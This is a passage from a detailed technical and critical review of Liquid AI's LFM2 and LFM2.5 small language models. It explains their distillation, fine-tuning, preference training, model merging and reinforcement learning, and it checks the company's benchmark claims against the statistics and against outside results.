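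Quantization also changes the parameters, so the same worry applies to a model meant to run at four bits. Two groups concluded in 2024 that rounding does more damage to models with more pretraining. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They tracked SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, over 11 trillion training tokens and found that the rounding error stayed fairly flat for most of the run and jumped only when its developers lowered the learning rate. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the rounding errors were similar once the learning rate had come down.

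This is reassuring about the token count, but less so about the finished model, because almost every released model has gone through that final drop. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging the parameters of several trained versions produced models that lost less from rounding than any of the versions did alone. Liquid AI merged LFM2 models for other reasons and may have gained this benefit too.

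### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next in the text. If the text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", the model gets no credit for predicting "mug". In distillation, a smaller model, the student, also learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to possible next tokens. The teacher might give "cup" 60 percent, "mug" 30 percent and thousands of other tokens the rest, so the student receives more information from each token of text.

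LFM2's teacher was an internal version of LFM1-7B, from Liquid AI's first generation. Recording its full output would have been impractical. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, each position in the text would take 131 kilobytes, or 1.3 billion gigabytes for 10 trillion tokens. Liquid AI kept only the 32 most probable tokens and their probabilities at each position, which takes about 128 bytes, a thousandth as much.

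The shortened list causes a problem for the usual measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero when the two agree. Developers often flatten both distributions before comparing them, by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature" above one, and rescaling the results to add up to one. The student then learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. Flattening also weakens the training signal, so developers multiply the divergence by τ² to compensate.

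If the list of teacher probabilities covers all 65,536 tokens, a high temperature flattens the teacher's and student's probabilities until they agree. If the list has only 32 tokens, the teacher's probabilities spread over those 32 while the student's spread over all 65,536, so the loss would penalize the student for tokens that Liquid AI had not stored. As the temperature rises, the divergence approaches ln(65,536/32), about 7.6, however good the student is, and the factor τ² makes the loss grow without limit.

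Liquid AI's solution splits the loss into a mass term and a shape term. The mass term compares the total probability that each model gives to the teacher's 32 tokens. Writing P for the teacher's total and Q for the student's, it is

P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

The shape term compares how the two models divide probability among those 32 tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities for them to sum to one. This term is multiplied by P and is the only one that uses the temperature. The temperature therefore flattens both models' distributions over the same 32 tokens, which removes the mismatch.

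A small example, with a list of two tokens instead of 32, shows the calculation:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "mug" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All other tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The teacher gives its two tokens a total probability of 0.9, and the student gives them 0.8. The mass term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Within the pair, the teacher's split is two thirds to one third and the student's is even. The divergence between these splits is 0.057, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives a shape term of 0.051. At a temperature of 2, the shape term is 0.053, so raising the temperature no longer inflates the loss.

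At a temperature of 1, the two terms add up to the full KL divergence except for the part that compares how the two models divide the remaining 10 percent among all the other tokens. The student gets no signal from the teacher about that split, so it has to learn it from ordinary next-token prediction, which Liquid AI used alongside distillation. Other researchers arrived at the same loss for that temperature around the same time by treating all the missing tokens as one "ghost token". Liquid AI added the step of applying the temperature only within the list.

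Liquid AI has not published the temperature it used, the balance between distillation and next-token prediction, or a comparison with a model trained without a teacher. The benefit of distillation is therefore unknown, but it probably required a lot of extra computation. Running a 7B model over one token takes about 14 billion operations, twice as many as training a 1.2B model on it. If Liquid AI stored the teacher's outputs, it could have reused them across the LFM2 sizes. If LFM2.5 had a 7B teacher for all 28 trillion tokens, the teacher alone would have needed about 4 × 10²³ operations, double the estimate for the student.

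### Fine-tuning on example answers

After pretraining, Liquid AI fine-tuned the LFM2 text models on 5.39 million examples from 67 sources. The mixture reflects the jobs that the company had in mind for small models:

| Type of example | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 26.6% | Open |
| Instruction following | 17.1% | Proprietary |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 13.2% | Proprietary |
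| Real-world chats | 10.1% | Open |
| Tool use | 10.1% | Proprietary |
| Preferred answers from preference data | 8.2% | Proprietary |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7.4% | Mixed |
| Long texts | 6.7% | Proprietary |
| Other | 0.6% | Mixed |

More than half of the examples come from entirely proprietary categories, so outsiders can't reproduce the training even for LFM2. Code has no category of its own, although the general-purpose data include some. The larger LFM2-8B-A1B had a different mixture, with 10 percent code and 26 percent mathematics. Four fifths of the examples are in English, and the rest are split equally among seven other languages. Liquid AI spread those languages across most of the categories so that the models would be trained on tool use in Korean, for instance, as well as conversation.

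To choose the proportions of data, Liquid AI trained for each skill separately to see roughly how good the model could become at it, then looked for a mixture that came close to those levels on all of them. People checked samples from every candidate dataset, and a group of language models graded the answers. Automatic filters removed refusals, malformed examples and stock phrases. Removing examples with nearly the same meaning cut the data most. The company also searched the data for questions from the benchmarks it planned to use, including paraphrases, and removed them.

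Liquid AI then sorted the examples from easy to hard. It had 12 language models, from 350 million to 235 billion parameters, attempt the questions that have checkable answers. Each question's score was the share of models that answered it correctly, so a question that nine models solved scored 0.75. Liquid AI trained another model to predict this score from the prompt, and used the predictions to order the training examples.

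The score only roughly measures how hard a question is for a 1.2B model, because seven of the 12 models used have at least 3.8 billion parameters. A question that all seven solve and none of the smaller models solve scores 0.58, near the middle of the range. Liquid AI attributes part of LFM2-2.6B's strong result in school mathematics to the ordering of the training data, but gives no result for the same data in random order.

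Pretraining and fine-tuning are less separate in these models than the names "Base" and "Instruct" suggest. When Saidzoda and colleagues tested LFM2.5-2.6B-Base on their English requests before retraining it, it produced the exact tool call 76.6 percent of the time, usually in Liquid AI's own format. A model trained only on ordinary web text would not know that format, so the Base model's training data must have included formatted tool calls. The same may be true of the 1.2B version.

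### Learning from better and worse answers

Fine-tuning trains a model on good answers but doesn't teach it which of its own habits to drop, so Liquid AI built pairs of better and worse answers from about a million conversations. The fine-tuned LFM2 model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a jury of language models scored these along with the one or two answers already in the dataset. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. Ties went to the model's own answers, since those resemble what it will write in use. For prompts that test instruction following, Liquid AI improved the chosen answer further with CLAIR, an AI revision method. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering.

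Training then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The starting point is an implicit reward for each answer:

r = β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Liquid AI set β to 5. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so many tiny changes can add up to a large reward for a long answer. To prevent this, Liquid AI divided each reward by the number of tokens in the answer.

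Suppose the new model has raised the log-probability of a chosen 100-token answer by 10 and that of a rejected 200-token answer by 12. The total rewards, which are five times these increases, are 50 and 60, so the rejected answer appears to be ahead and training would make a large correction. Per token, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.3, so the chosen answer already leads by 0.2 and the correction is much smaller. DPO, a standard loss for such pairs, is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward and σ turns any number into a value between zero and one. The loss is about 10 for the total rewards and 0.60 for the rewards per token.

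This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Liquid AI's general formula therefore allows an additional term, σ(chosen reward per token) − σ(rejected reward per token), which can help keep each answer's probability stable. The formula also allows a minimum margin between the chosen and rejected answers. One published example combines the DPO loss with a margin of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 on the additional term. Liquid AI does not specify which combination produced the released models.

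Each example in the preference data was limited to 1,024 tokens, so this stage taught LFM2 little about long answers. For the Thinking model in January, Liquid AI changed how it picked the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model wrote five varied answers and a sixth by always choosing the most probable next token. If an answer got stuck repeating itself, it became the rejected one regardless of its score.

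### Merging several models into one

The last step for LFM2 was to combine the parameters of several fine-tuned models. This needs no further training, so Liquid AI could try many combinations and keep whichever scored best. The simplest method, a "model soup", takes a weighted average of each parameter. Another method, task arithmetic, subtracts the parameters of a shared starting model from those of each fine-tuned model to isolate the changes from fine-tuning, then adds a weighted sum of those changes back to the starting model.

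Changes from different models can cancel each other out when averaged. If three models changed one parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the average is only +0.1. The TIES method discards the smallest changes in each model, finds whether the positive or negative changes have the greater total, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example the positive total is greater, so the result is +0.3. DARE instead drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, doubling them if half were dropped. DELLA does the same but is more likely to drop small changes than large ones.

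Merging became more important in LFM2.5, at least for the Thinking model. Liquid AI trained separate versions for reasoning, mathematics and tool use, and merged them repeatedly. For example, when training for tool use weakened the model's mathematics, Liquid AI restored it by merging in an earlier mathematics version. The final model has 25 versions in its family tree. Liquid AI found that this approach avoided the interference between skills that comes from training on everything at once, and that it let small teams work in parallel.

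For LFM2, Liquid AI chose among merged models by comparing their scores on public benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and several languages, the same areas in which it then reported results. A model chosen this way wins partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky on those questions, so its published scores may be slightly higher than it would achieve on new ones.

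## How capable is the general-purpose text model, and how far can its scores be trusted?

In the launch post, Liquid AI calls LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct best in class at knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and tool use. The evidence is seven benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a program scores:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options |
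| MMLU-Pro | Answer about 12,000 questions from 14 subjects, most with ten options |
| IFEval | Obey rules that a program can check, such as "use no commas", in 541 prompts |
| IFBench | Do the same with less familiar rules, in about 300 prompts |
| Multi-IF | Keep obeying such rules through three turns of conversation, in several languages |
| AIME25 | Solve 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition for school students |
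| BFCLv3 | Call the right software function with the right arguments, sometimes over several turns |

Two weeks later, in the post on the Thinking model, Liquid AI added results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. All scores are percentages:

| | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | Granite-4.0-H-1B | Granite-4.0-1B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
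|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.89 | 34.85 | 24.34 | 24.24 | 24.24 | 16.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.35 | 42.91 | 27.64 | 33.53 | 14.04 | 20.80 |
| IFEval | 86.23 | 73.68 | 80.08 | 79.61 | 63.25 | 52.37 |
| IFBench | 47.33 | 21.33 | 24.93 | 21.00 | 20.47 | 15.93 |
| Multi-IF | 60.98 | 56.48 | 47.56 | 43.65 | 44.31 | 30.16 |
| AIME25 | 14.00 | 9.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| BFCLv3 | 49.12 | 46.30 | 50.69 | 52.43 | 16.64 | 21.44 |
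| GSM8K | 64.52 | 33.66 | 69.60 | 73.42 | 42.15 | 39.04 |
| MATH-500 | 63.20 | 70.40 | 47.20 | 44.80 | 45.20 | 23.40 |

LFM2.5 comes first on six of the seven launch tests, although Gemma is the only smaller model in the comparison. Both of IBM's Granite models score higher on the seventh, BFCLv3, so Liquid AI's table contradicts its claim about tool use. Whether its mathematics claim holds depends on the test. LFM2.5 leads on AIME25, but Qwen beats it on MATH-500 and both Granite models beat it on GSM8K.

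The clearest lead is in instruction following. On IFBench, LFM2.5 scores 47.33, almost twice as much as the next best model, Granite-4.0-H-1B.

IFBench is more informative here than IFEval, because models can get good at IFEval's familiar rules without getting better at following instructions in general. IFBench uses new rules to catch this. LFM2-1.2B had that weakness. It scored 74.89 on IFEval in December, slightly above Qwen, but only 20.70 on IFBench, slightly below. LFM2.5 more than doubled the IFBench score. Reinforcement learning probably helped, since a program can check whether the model obeys rules like these and reward it when it does. IFBench's rules were public before LFM2.5 came out, and Liquid AI has not disclosed whether its training tasks resembled them.

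All three instruction tests check only the form of an answer. If the prompt asks for a summary with three bullet points and no commas, a summary that meets those requirements can get full marks even if it misreports the article. A high score is still useful to developers whose software parses the model's output, because that software breaks when the format is wrong.

Liquid AI's IFEval score of 86.23 is also an average of four ways of counting. If a prompt contains three rules and the model obeys two, counting by prompt gives zero, while counting by rule gives two thirds. Each count has a strict version and a loose version, which allows extras such as an introductory line. The average is higher than the strict count by prompt, which some other developers publish, so the two aren't directly comparable.

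### How much of the lead could be luck?

On GPQA Diamond, 38.89 percent means 77 right answers out of 198, and Qwen's 34.85 percent means 69. A different 198 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share p of right answers to n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

LFM2.5's score has a standard error of √(0.389 × 0.611/198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Qwen's is about the same, which gives the gap between the two models a standard error of 4.8 points. The gap is only 4 points, so it could easily be luck.

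Because both models answered the same questions, they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. LFM2.5 must have got eight more of these right than Qwen did. If there were 12 such questions, LFM2.5 got 10 right and Qwen got 2, which would be fairly convincing evidence that LFM2.5 is better. A split of 49 to 41 would not be convincing, and that would be the result if there were 90 such questions, about the number to expect if the two models' successes were unrelated. Liquid AI has not published the models' answers to individual questions.

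The same calculation for each launch test gives:

| Benchmark | Best rival | LFM2.5's lead, in points | Approximate standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| IFEval | Granite-4.0-H-1B | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| IFBench | Granite-4.0-H-1B | 22.4 | 3.8 |
| Multi-IF | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| AIME25 | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.7 | 8.3 |
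| BFCLv3 | Granite-4.0-1B | −3.3 | 1 |

These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because models of this size tend to miss the same questions. As a rough rule, a lead of less than two standard errors may be chance. By that rule, the leads on GPQA and AIME25 may be chance, and the IFBench lead is secure. The MMLU-Pro lead is probably real but too small for a user to notice. Granite's lead in tool use is also probably real.

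AIME25 is a poor test for models this small. LFM2.5 scored 14 percent, or about four of the 30 problems, and Qwen scored 9.33 percent, or about three. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reports that benchmarks designed for large models are too hard for small ones and give unstable results.

The AIME25 scores also don't fit Liquid AI's description of its method. AIME25 has 30 problems, so a single run can only score a multiple of 3.33 percent. Llama's score of 0.33 percent equals one right answer in 300 attempts, so Liquid AI must have averaged about ten runs. But it reports using greedy decoding for the instruct models. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so every run should give the same answers. Either the runs included some randomness, or tiny rounding differences in the hardware changed the answers.

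### How can a model score below chance?

A model guessing at random would score about 25 percent on GPQA, give or take 3 points. Gemma and both Granite models score in that range, so their results can't be distinguished from guessing. Llama's score of 16.57 percent is well below that range.

The most likely explanation is that the grading program couldn't find a final letter in many of Llama's answers. For this test, Liquid AI followed the method of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that evaluates AI models. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a letter, which the program extracts. An answer scores zero if the model rambles, omits the letter or reaches the length limit before giving one, whereas a random guess would be right one time in four. If Llama's extracted answers were no better than guesses, the program would have to have missed about a third of all its answers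 to produce a score of 16.57. Liquid AI has not published the actual share.

A month earlier, in December, Liquid AI had tested the same Llama model by a different method and reported 28.84. According to *LFM2 Technical Report*, the grader compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest as the answer. This gave every question a readable answer without the model having to write one. Each question was also run ten times with the options in different orders, because models can favour a particular position.

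The change of method lowered Llama's score but seems to have helped Qwen, which rose from 27.72 to 34.85, presumably because it could now reason in writing before choosing. The December method measures which answer a model favours immediately, while January's also measures whether the model can work towards an answer and present it properly. January's method is closer to how people use a chat model, but its scores don't separate what a model knows from how well it presents its answers.

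### Did LFM2.5 really improve on LFM2?

The launch post doesn't include LFM2-1.2B in its text table, so anyone who wants to measure the improvement has to compare January's scores with December's. Three rivals appear in both sets of results. Those models hadn't changed, so any movement in their scores comes from the testing:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-1.7B | LFM2-1.2B → LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct |
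|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 28.84 → 16.57 | 21.07 → 24.24 | 27.72 → 34.85 | 31.47 → 38.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.37 → 20.80 | 13.72 → 14.04 | 43.04 → 42.91 | 19.71 → 44.35 |
| IFEval | 52.39 → 52.37 | 62.90 → 63.25 | 73.98 → 73.68 | 74.89 → 86.23 |
| IFBench | 16.86 → 15.93 | 17.72 → 20.47 | 21.27 → 21.33 | 20.70 → 47.33 |
| Multi-IF | 29.43 → 30.16 | 44.49 → 44.31 | 56.28 → 56.48 | 45.28 → 60.98 |
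| GSM8K | 35.71 → 39.04 | 59.59 → 42.15 | 51.40 → 33.66 | 58.30 → 64.52 |
| MATH-500 | 25.00 → 23.40 | 43.40 → 45.20 | 70.00 → 70.40 | 42.40 → 63.20 |

On five of these tests, the rivals' scores moved by less than 3 points, while Liquid AI's rose by 11 to 27. Those gains are much too large for the change of method to explain. On GPQA, however, LFM2.5 gained 7.4 points, about as much as Qwen did, even though the Qwen model itself hadn't changed. So the GPQA scores aren't good evidence that LFM2.5 knows more science than LFM2.

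The GSM8K scores are even less reliable. In December, Liquid AI gave Gemma and Llama an extra instruction on how to format their answers. It also used loose scoring, which accepts any reply containing the right number, because Gemma did badly under exact matching. Gemma scored 59.59, slightly ahead of LFM2-1.2B. In January, Gemma scored 42.15, far behind LFM2.5. Liquid AI's January notes on methods don't cover GSM8K, so it is unclear whether the company dropped the extra instruction for Gemma, the loose scoring or both.

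Qwen's 33.66 on GSM8K is hard to believe. The same model scored 70.40 on the much harder MATH-500, and 85.60 on GSM8K when it was allowed to reason first. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured 76.04 percent on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version without chat training. Chat training is unlikely to destroy more than half of a model's ability at school arithmetic, so most of LFM2.5's 31-point lead over Qwen on this test is probably an artefact of the prompt or the grader.

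Liquid AI had a good reason to write its own graders. Small models often give the right answer in a format that standard graders mark wrong. The company's December software recognised the formatting habits of five model families, including its rivals'. But a developer that writes both the model and the grader will naturally notice its own model's formatting problems first, and even a grader written in good faith can score a rival's model unfairly, as seems to have happened to Qwen.

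### What have outsiders measured?

Luo and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, tested LFM2.5-1.2B-Base as a comparison for a model of their own. They ran every model through the same software on 15 benchmarks, four of them in mathematics and code and 11 in reasoning and knowledge. Where a question could be posed in two formats, each model got credit for its better one. The average scores, in percent, include:

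| Base model | Mathematics and code | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.48 | 67.75 |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | 51.61 | 66.51 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 47.36 | 56.73 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 36.24 | 59.83 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 34.70 | 52.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.41 | 60.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.35 | 32.61 |

LFM2.5 does well for its size on these tests. In reasoning and knowledge, it roughly matches a Llama model with more than twice as many parameters, and it beats that model in mathematics and code. But Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 45 percent larger than LFM2.5, and Falcon-H1-1.5B, which is about 30 percent larger, each beat it on 14 of the 15 tests. The exception is the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Falcon-H1-1.5B was already available in January, but Liquid AI left it out of its launch table. The Qwen and Falcon models were stronger starting points for a developer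 who had memory to spare and cared most about mathematics or code.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. Gemma scores 49.40 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense with two options per question. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the set-up may suit Gemma badly. Luo and colleagues also tested only Base, and Liquid AI's later training changed the model a great deal.

The launch post doesn't say whether the extra pretraining or the later training improved LFM2.5 more. On MMLU-Pro, Base scored 17.74 in Luo and colleagues' test, close to the 19.71 that Liquid AI reported for LFM2-1.2B and far below Instruct's 44.35. On the original MMLU, which depends more on recall, Base scored 57.50 and LFM2-1.2B 55.23. These scores suggest that most of the MMLU-Pro gain came after pretraining, when the model learned to work through questions in writing, and that LFM2.5 stores only slightly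 more knowledge than its predecessor. The evidence is indirect, because the tests used different software and a base model can lose marks for not finishing its answer in the expected form.

For the Instruct model itself, the best outside figures are those of Artificial Analysis, which LLMBase's *liquidai Models* reproduces:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| IFBench | 43.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.6% |
| τ²-Bench (simulated customer service) | 10.8% |
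| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.8% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (difficult command-line work) | 0% |
| Long-context reasoning | 0% |

The IFBench result is 3.5 points lower than Liquid AI's but still far above any rival's score in the launch table, which is good evidence of the model's main strength. The GPQA result is 6.3 points lower, or about 12 questions, even though Liquid AI says it followed Artificial Analysis's method. It is also below the 34.85 that Liquid AI reported for Qwen. A fair ranking would need results for both models from the same tester, but the 4-point lead over Qwen that Liquid AI reported means little when two testers' scores for the same model differ by 6 points.

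Each question in the long-context reasoning test comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, but LFM2.5 can take in only 32,768, so its score of zero isn't a sign that it reads badly.

### Why is tool use so hard to score?

LFM2.5 scores 49 percent on BFCLv3 and 11 percent on τ²-Bench, although both test tool use. Many BFCLv3 tasks need only one round of function calls. In τ²-Bench, the model has to talk to a customer, follow company policy and use several tools in the right order, and one mistake can make the whole task fail. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete a ten-step task only 35 percent of the time.

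Success at calling tools depends on format as well as judgement. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 100 simple requests. Each prompt named the tool and gave every value to fill in, so the model only had to copy them into JSON, a standard format for structured data. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best, at 79 percent, but only after the researchers' software removed any text surrounding the JSON. Of 1,000 replies from all the models, only five were valid JSON without this step.

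In one set of runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B handled every calculation, email and to-do request correctly but failed all 20 weather requests, purely because of formatting. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 72 to 32 percent when Shahriar and Mastoi switched from greedy decoding to random sampling. These are older models, and most had no chat training, so LFM2.5 should do better. But a parser or sampling setting can greatly change the tool-use score of a model this small.

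LFM2.5 normally writes a tool call as a line of Python between two special markers, so software can find it easily. Liquid AI wrote its own adapter so that BFCLv3 could read this format. This is reasonable, because the benchmark would otherwise have marked correct calls as wrong, but developers need a similar adapter to get similar results. The model can also write calls in JSON if asked, though Liquid AI gives no separate score for that. BFCLv3 is only one measure of tool calling. *SimpleTool* (2026), which presents a faster way to generate function calls, uses five benchmarks, including one for controlling a mobile phone.

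Developers can make up for some of these failures outside the model. Software can reject any call that doesn't match the tool's definition and send the error back for another attempt. *KiranaBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models run a simulated neighbourhood shop, handles unusable calls this way and deducts a minute of shop time for each. Such checks catch a missing argument but not a correctly formatted email to the wrong person.

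### Which jobs suit the model?

The model card on Hugging Face recommends Instruct for agents, for extracting data and for answering questions from retrieved documents, and advises against using it for programming or for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Test results support both warnings. In Luo and colleagues' test, Base solved about a quarter of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and Instruct scored only 2.3 percent on SciCode. On GPQA, which tests knowledge, Instruct's score of 38.89 was the best in the table, but it still got about three in five questions wrong.

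The scores only partly support the recommendation for agents. They justify using Instruct for one or two tool calls, such as setting a timer or looking up an appointment, with a check on each, but not for long jobs it runs alone. Liquid AI recommends the Thinking model for work that involves planning a sequence of calls, and Instruct for chat and creative writing.

The model is plausibly good at extracting data and answering questions about documents, because the text supplies the facts and the model mainly has to follow instructions about what to return. But none of the nine published benchmarks tests either task. IFBench, for example, would not detect a wrong total in a correctly formatted invoice record.

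A company considering the model for such work should therefore test it on its own documents, at the precision it plans to use. The launch post gives speeds for a four-bit version but doesn't specify which precision produced the scores. A few dozen examples are enough to identify a model that fails often, but not to tell which of two decent models is better. Distinguishing a model that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is right 85 percent takes about 460 examples if each model gets its own set. It usually takes fewer if the company runs both models on the same documents and compares their answers one by one.

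## What does the model gain by reasoning before it answers?

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking on January 20, 2026, two weeks after the first five models. It has the same design and size as Instruct, but before each answer it writes a reasoning trace in which it works through the problem and checks its results.

Writing out its reasoning helps the model because it does a limited amount of calculation for each token. To give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it must find the answer in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

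Liquid AI compared the model with Instruct and with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, in which Alibaba's model also writes a trace. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.89 | 37.86 | 36.93 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.35 | 49.65 | 56.68 |
| IFEval | 86.23 | 88.42 | 71.65 |
| IFBench | 47.33 | 44.85 | 25.88 |
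| Multi-IF | 60.98 | 69.33 | 60.33 |
| GSM8K | 64.52 | 85.60 | 85.60 |
| MATH-500 | 63.20 | 87.96 | 81.92 |
| AIME25 | 14.00 | 31.73 | 36.27 |
| BFCLv3 | 49.12 | 56.97 | 55.41 |

The model's scores improved most in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 63 to 88 percent, and it solved an average of nine or ten of the 30 AIME25 problems, up from about four. Its score also rose from 61 to 69 percent on Multi-IF and from 49 to 57 percent on BFCLv3, which tests tool use.

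Reasoning first didn't raise scores on GPQA or IFBench. The Thinking model scored one point lower than Instruct on GPQA, or about two questions, and 2.5 points lower on IFBench. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On GPQA, Instruct also writes some reasoning before it picks an option, so the test compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Longer reasoning also can't supply chemistry facts the model never learned.

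Larger models seem to gain more from reasoning on science questions. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites graduate-level science scores for Qwen3's 4B model of 41.7 percent without thinking and 55.9 percent with it. In Liquid AI's tests, thinking raised Qwen3-1.7B's GPQA score by only two points.

Reasoning didn't make the model more reliable about facts either. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports third-party scores on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers. The Thinking model scored −83 and Instruct scored −75 on a scale from −100 to 100. The score alone doesn't show whether the Thinking model recalled fewer facts or guessed more often.

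In its launch post, Liquid AI lists programming among the tasks at which the Thinking model excels, but in the model card it advises against using the model for programming. None of the nine benchmarks tests programming.

### Does it beat Qwen3-1.7B?

Liquid AI says that the model matches or exceeds Qwen3-1.7B on most reasoning benchmarks. It scores higher on six of the nine tests and ties on one, but three of those six test instruction following, where it leads by 9 to 19 points. On the five tests of knowledge and mathematics, the two models are about even. Qwen's 7-point lead on MMLU-Pro is reliable because the test has so many questions. Its lead on AIME25 is only one to two problems and could be luck.

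The Thinking model's lead on MATH-500 is also doubtful. In *LFM-1B-Math*, an earlier experiment with reasoning, Liquid AI measured 89.56 percent for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on, averaged over 32 runs. That is almost 8 points higher than the score it reported for Qwen in January, and slightly higher than the Thinking model's own.

The GSM8K result also looks odd. Liquid AI averaged five runs for each thinking model, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, but reports no variation between LFM2.5's runs. A model that samples its answers to more than a thousand problems is unlikely to get exactly the same number right five times.

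Liquid AI's claim that its model has 40 percent fewer parameters than Qwen3-1.7B is wrong. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 1.7 billion parameters for its model, and the base version's repository takes up 3.45 gigabytes, or about 1.72 billion parameters at two bytes each. LFM2.5 has 1.17 billion, which is 32 percent fewer. Without the vocabulary tables, the counts are about 1.04 billion for LFM2.5 and 1.4 billion for Qwen, a difference of 26 percent. The 40 percent figure may come from counting Qwen's vocabulary table twice, once for input and once for output, which would bring its total to about 2 billion.

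### Practice on answers that a program can check

The model first learned to reason by imitating reasoning traces in its mid-training and fine-tuning data. After preference alignment, Liquid AI trained it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

Liquid AI used a variant of a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a mathematics problem, it works like this:

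1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts each final answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

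Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Other groups of eight give:

| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
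| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. The group average also replaces the "critic", a second model that some methods train to predict how well the first will do.

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Liquid AI dropped such groups so that they wouldn't take up space in the training batches. They are common when problems are too hard. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time fails all eight attempts in 85 percent of groups, compared with 17 percent of groups if it solves the problem 20 percent of the time. For its earlier mathematics model, Liquid AI generated 13 answers per problem and kept only problems that the model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

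Filtering can't help with a kind of task that the model never solves. For such tasks, Labonne, Liquid AI's head of pre-training, recommends going back to supervised fine-tuning and adding similar examples (*Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, 2026).

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step Liquid AI left out. With that step, a correct answer would have an advantage of 2.65 if it were the only success in a group of eight, and 1 if half the group succeeded. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5, so a single lucky answer to a very hard problem has less influence.

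Because a simple rule can't check responses to open-ended requests, Liquid AI had another language model grade them, which makes the reward less certain.

### Separate specialists

Liquid AI began the reinforcement learning with instruction following, then branched into specialised versions, which it later merged. Each had its own rewards, settings and tests. If a change to the tool-use rewards made the tool-use version worse, the team could find the cause without searching through a run that mixed every skill.

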